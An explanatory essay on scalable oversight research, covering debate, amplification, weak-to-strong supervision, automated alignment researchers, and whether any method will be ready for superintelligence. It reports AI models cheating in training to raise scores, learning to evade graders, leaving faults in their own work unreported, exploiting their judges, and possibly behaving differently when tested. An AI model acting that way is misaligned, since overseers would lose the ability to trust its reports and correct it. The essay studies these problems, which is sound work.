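The case for better graders is that they could reduce cheating in training. In lectures given the same month, which Christiano and Wiblin published as a podcast, Christiano argues that today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. A grader that catches more cheating removes some of the reward for it. Debate had roughly this effect on mathematics problems, keeping an AI judge reliable for longer. The grader only has to work until the next model arrives, when a developer can replace it.

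However, a few generations may not take long. Christiano told Patel that there is maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In that case, better graders could stop helping just as mistakes become most dangerous.

Better graders could also give developers false confidence. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the grader catches 60 of those cases. If training removes exactly those 60, the model still cheats on 40 tasks, but the grader no longer detects any cheating.

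Christiano doesn't treat a clean record as proof of safety. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and thinks developers may need to slow down or stop. His main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which Wiblin describes as working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. According to Patel, the hope for later generations is that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence while speeding up AI research. Developers would then also need better graders to train the systems that do this work.

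### Oversight for the handover

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is reasonably optimistic that debate and related methods can help people oversee somewhat smarter AI, but he doubts that they can scale to arbitrarily powerful systems. He would aim them at systems whose general ability is about human level or somewhat higher, even if they are far better than people in narrow fields. He wants researchers to test oversight against AI systems that try to subvert it, and to look for reward hacks that human reviewers would usually miss. He also hopes for better AI work on questions that are hard to check, such as philosophy, strategy and safety research itself.

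This target is much easier than the one set in 2018, because an oversight method would only have to work until AI systems had helped people develop a better one. Some researchers think Greenblatt sets the limit too low. They think methods that draw on the strong model's own knowledge could plausibly work for far more capable systems, and that some form of debate could too, but only with substantial new ideas.

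Jan Leike has a similar target. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) reports that he doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He is more hopeful about what he calls the "much easier" task of building a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

It is hard to know when such trust is justified. Leike conceded in January 2026 that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very little evidence about much more autonomous systems. An AI doing alignment research would work independently for long periods, and its mistakes would affect later systems.

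Models also tend not to report faults in their own work. Greenblatt attributes this to reinforcement learning penalising models for pointing them out. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found that it would overlook a glaring problem, then identify it immediately when asked. Developers can already automate asking by adding a critic, but this helps less with research, where the reviewer may not know what to ask.

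People can still test an AI system that does research at about human level, for example by giving it problems that human researchers have solved but not published, or by planting errors in papers to see whether it reports them. These tests become less informative once the system does work that no human researcher could have done, and Irving expects the sharp change at that point.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

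OpenAI adopted the same target in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under Leike and its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. According to Transformer, the team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher".

OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced weak-to-strong supervision in December 2023. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever left, ten months into a plan that was to run until July 2027. Team members had also worked on CriticGPT and prover-verifier games, which OpenAI published soon afterwards, in mid-2024.

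Ten months is too short to test this kind of research programme, so the team's end is poor evidence about whether its methods work. It does suggest that a company may not keep a long-term research commitment, which is a risk for any method that needs years of steady work.

Leike continued to pursue the goal at Anthropic. In April 2026 AI agents there outperformed human researchers at research on weak-to-strong supervision, and Wen, Leike and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical. Their agents had a score to improve, but the Superalignment plan also needed an AI researcher whose work people could trust when no score was available.

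### Automated research on failures that benchmarks can measure

AI agents that do research could bring better oversight sooner because they are cheap and can work in parallel. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study in which agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

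1. Four agents review the published research on one type of failure.
2. Five other agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks.
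5. The agents share their results and try again.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

Each method is scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closes on each benchmark. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or about 43%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets zero overall, however well it does on the others. The scoring program also disqualifies methods that clearly make the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

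For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases the models also behaved better in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

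An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training. The same amount would pay for 6.4 hours of one researcher's time. If agents could improve debate or amplification in the same way, a research team could try hundreds of protocols in the time it now takes to test a few.

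### Checking AI research on oversight

Oversight research is harder to automate. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because they could use a benchmark to check whether a fix worked. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment can miss its errors. Chen and colleagues name scalable oversight as one such task.

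The plan to have AI develop better oversight is therefore partly circular. Suppose agents design a new debate protocol and report that it catches 95% of the faults that people plant in payment software. People can confirm that figure because they know how to plant faults such as a missing lock. They also need to know whether the protocol catches faults that no person would think of, which the experiment can't measure. If they then use the protocol to review the agents' later research, a weakness in the protocol could hide mistakes in that research, including mistakes about the protocol itself.

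Even honest errors could spread quickly. Suppose 90 of 100 AI-written results are sound, and reviewers accept 95% of the sound ones and half of the flawed ones. They accept about 90 results, and five of those, or 5.5%, are wrong. If a later result depends on 20 of the accepted ones and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 32%. Transformer compares this danger to a fraudulent 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that helped steer research for nearly 20 years, possibly in the wrong direction. AI research could go as far wrong within months.

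Chen and colleagues found that agents working with only one benchmark produced improvements that didn't carry over to other tests. Researchers can collect several independent benchmarks for sycophancy, but they have none that measures what they care about in the oversight of work that nobody can check. Weak-to-strong experiments come closest, but they use small models in place of people, and in April several agents raised the score without solving the problem.

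The study also found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. Resolution, by contrast, expects to depend on human judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, because models' judgment isn't yet as good as that of the best researchers. Both may be right, since agents that get a score after every attempt can discover bad ideas by trial and error, but without a score someone has to recognise them in advance.

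Proofs partly solve this problem, since a computer can check them however they were found. Resolution plans to screen out false progress with both proofs and experiments, so that each can catch mistakes the other misses. A proof still depends on its definitions, and Resolution suggests that choosing good ones may be the hardest part of mathematics. For example, a theorem showing that debaters can't mislead a judge is of little use if its definition of "mislead" leaves out manipulation.

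People could also improve oversight in small steps, using methods that work on today's models to check the research behind each improvement. This could succeed if each round removes more errors than it adds, but nobody has measured whether that happens in alignment research. Resolution itself isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved aren't trying to deceive anyone.

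### Oversight for superintelligence

Irving thinks researchers should study superintelligence directly instead of relying on today's methods to carry over. He told 80,000 Hours that the companies' mixture of methods could work, but that he knows of no strong argument that it will. Because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, companies experiment on their most advanced models. Resolution wants to add mathematical models of superintelligent systems and small experiments that try to reproduce problems that may appear only in superintelligence.

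In one of these models, a superintelligent system would have a large stock of heuristics, mental shortcuts that produce an answer without explicit reasoning. Irving points out that people often guess an answer and then make up reasons for it. A debater that works this way might be right without being able to show why, and a judge who relied on its reasons could reach the wrong verdict. Researchers could ask whether a protocol still leads to the truth with such debaters. According to Irving, nobody can currently prove that any scalable oversight method would lead to the truth in this case, even in a simplified setting.

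The goal in Resolution is what the paper calls an asymptotic guarantee. For debate, this would be a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low once training time, data and similar quantities are large enough. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for them. The plan is to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

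A guarantee of this kind might still require more training than is feasible. If the chance of unsafe behaviour fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training, reducing it from 1% to 0.1% would take 100 times as much training. Resolution also considers debate useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training can't reach them. UK AISI's safety case left this problem open.

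Resolution doesn't know of any approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, so it plans to pursue several. If five approaches each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67%. If the same obstacle could block all five, that chance would be closer to 20%. Irving expects obfuscated arguments to be such an obstacle for most scalable oversight methods. That is a good reason for Resolution to fund other areas too, such as the theory of how neural networks learn.

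Resolution plans to spend its $160 million grant on researchers, AI models to do part of the theoretical work, and small and medium-sized experiments. One stated purpose is to find evidence of why alignment is hard. A convincing demonstration that a training method fails for superintelligence would pay off if companies stopped using it.

Resolution may not have enough time. It launched in June 2026 and aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by June 2028. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2029. If he is right, Resolution would reach its planned size at most a year before superintelligence, and would then still have to persuade companies to adopt its results.

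Irving replies that he thinks AI can take over theoretical work sooner than experimental work, because models are best at tasks where a program can check the result. He also accepts that superintelligence could take ten years, and he wants developers to slow down now. He says the methods that work may be two to ten times slower than those that don't, which would make them hard for companies in a race to adopt. Even a pause of a few months could give companies time to use them.

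### The case that no method will be ready

Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected aligning superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that human raters make predictable errors, which a capable model can learn to exploit. He also argued that setting AI systems against one another stops working once they are capable enough to coordinate, and that people have to succeed on their first attempt with a dangerously capable system because they may not survive a failure.

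Debaters and critics have both already learned to exploit their judges in experiments, which is a milder version of the first problem. Supporters of debate can reply to the second that training rewards each side for defeating the other, which discourages cooperation, and that researchers can look for signs of cooperation in weaker models first. Yudkowsky's argument would still apply if a more capable system recognised those tests and behaved differently in them, and no experiment on current models can rule that out.

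He first claimed that a working method might exist that no company would use. The Superalignment team was short-lived, which supports this concern, as does Irving's worry that a race would keep companies from using slower methods. Irving is less pessimistic about whether people could coordinate. He told 80,000 Hours that an agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could probably slow development.

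Even if Yudkowsky is right, critics could catch double charges in payment software, but his view implies that such successes shouldn't reassure anyone about superintelligence. Oversight research could do more harm than good if these successes persuaded developers to continue when they would otherwise have stopped.

### How the arrival date changes the comparison

Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2029, though he told 80,000 Hours that he hopes it will take ten or twenty years. The table compares the three methods if it arrives then and if it arrives much later, near 2050.

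An asterisk marks an inference from the evidence, as opposed to a finding or a view that researchers have stated.

| Method | Likely use if superintelligence arrives in 2028–29 | What might still be missing then | What a date near 2050 would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Critics and short debates that reduce reward hacking in training* | A solution to obfuscated arguments; Irving knew of no good one in June 2026 | Tests of long debates on models that can sustain them* |
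| Amplification | Splitting long reviews into steps that people or models can check* | Evidence that more levels of splitting give better answers* | Trials on real tasks, to learn which ones split well and how errors build up* |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | A score for comparing training methods, as in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment | A clear gain on a production model; the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 found none | Training on early human judgments, then scoring the results once the true outcomes are known* |

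If Irving's date is right, researchers have about two years to take a new idea from a first experiment to the training of a frontier model. Debate is probably in the best position, because a developer can add a critic to existing training and measure the effect within weeks. Amplification would gain least, because its distinctive promise depends on depth, and trials so far have found no benefit from depth. Weak-to-strong supervision would be more useful as a measure than as a training method. The handover and superintelligence could also come only months apart, leaving people little time to check AI researchers' work.

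A date near 2050 would favour different work. The best length limit for a critic in 2026 will probably be of little use for the models of 2040, but a theorem about debate would still hold wherever its assumptions did. Small improvements would also add up, because developers could use them on many generations of models. The handover could be gradual, with people checking each kind of research before they stopped reviewing its individual results.

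Researchers would also have time to wait for answers that nobody can check today. Christiano and colleagues' original example was the design of a city's transit system, which takes about ten years to evaluate. Judges could choose between real designs in 2027, with some judges using a debate to help them decide, and researchers could find out in 2037 how well the chosen designs had worked. This would test oversight on the kind of question it is meant for.

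Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence will arrive by November 2027, which is even earlier than Irving's date. In that case, Resolution would not yet have reached its planned size, and developers would have to rely mostly on the graders, critics and monitoring they already use.
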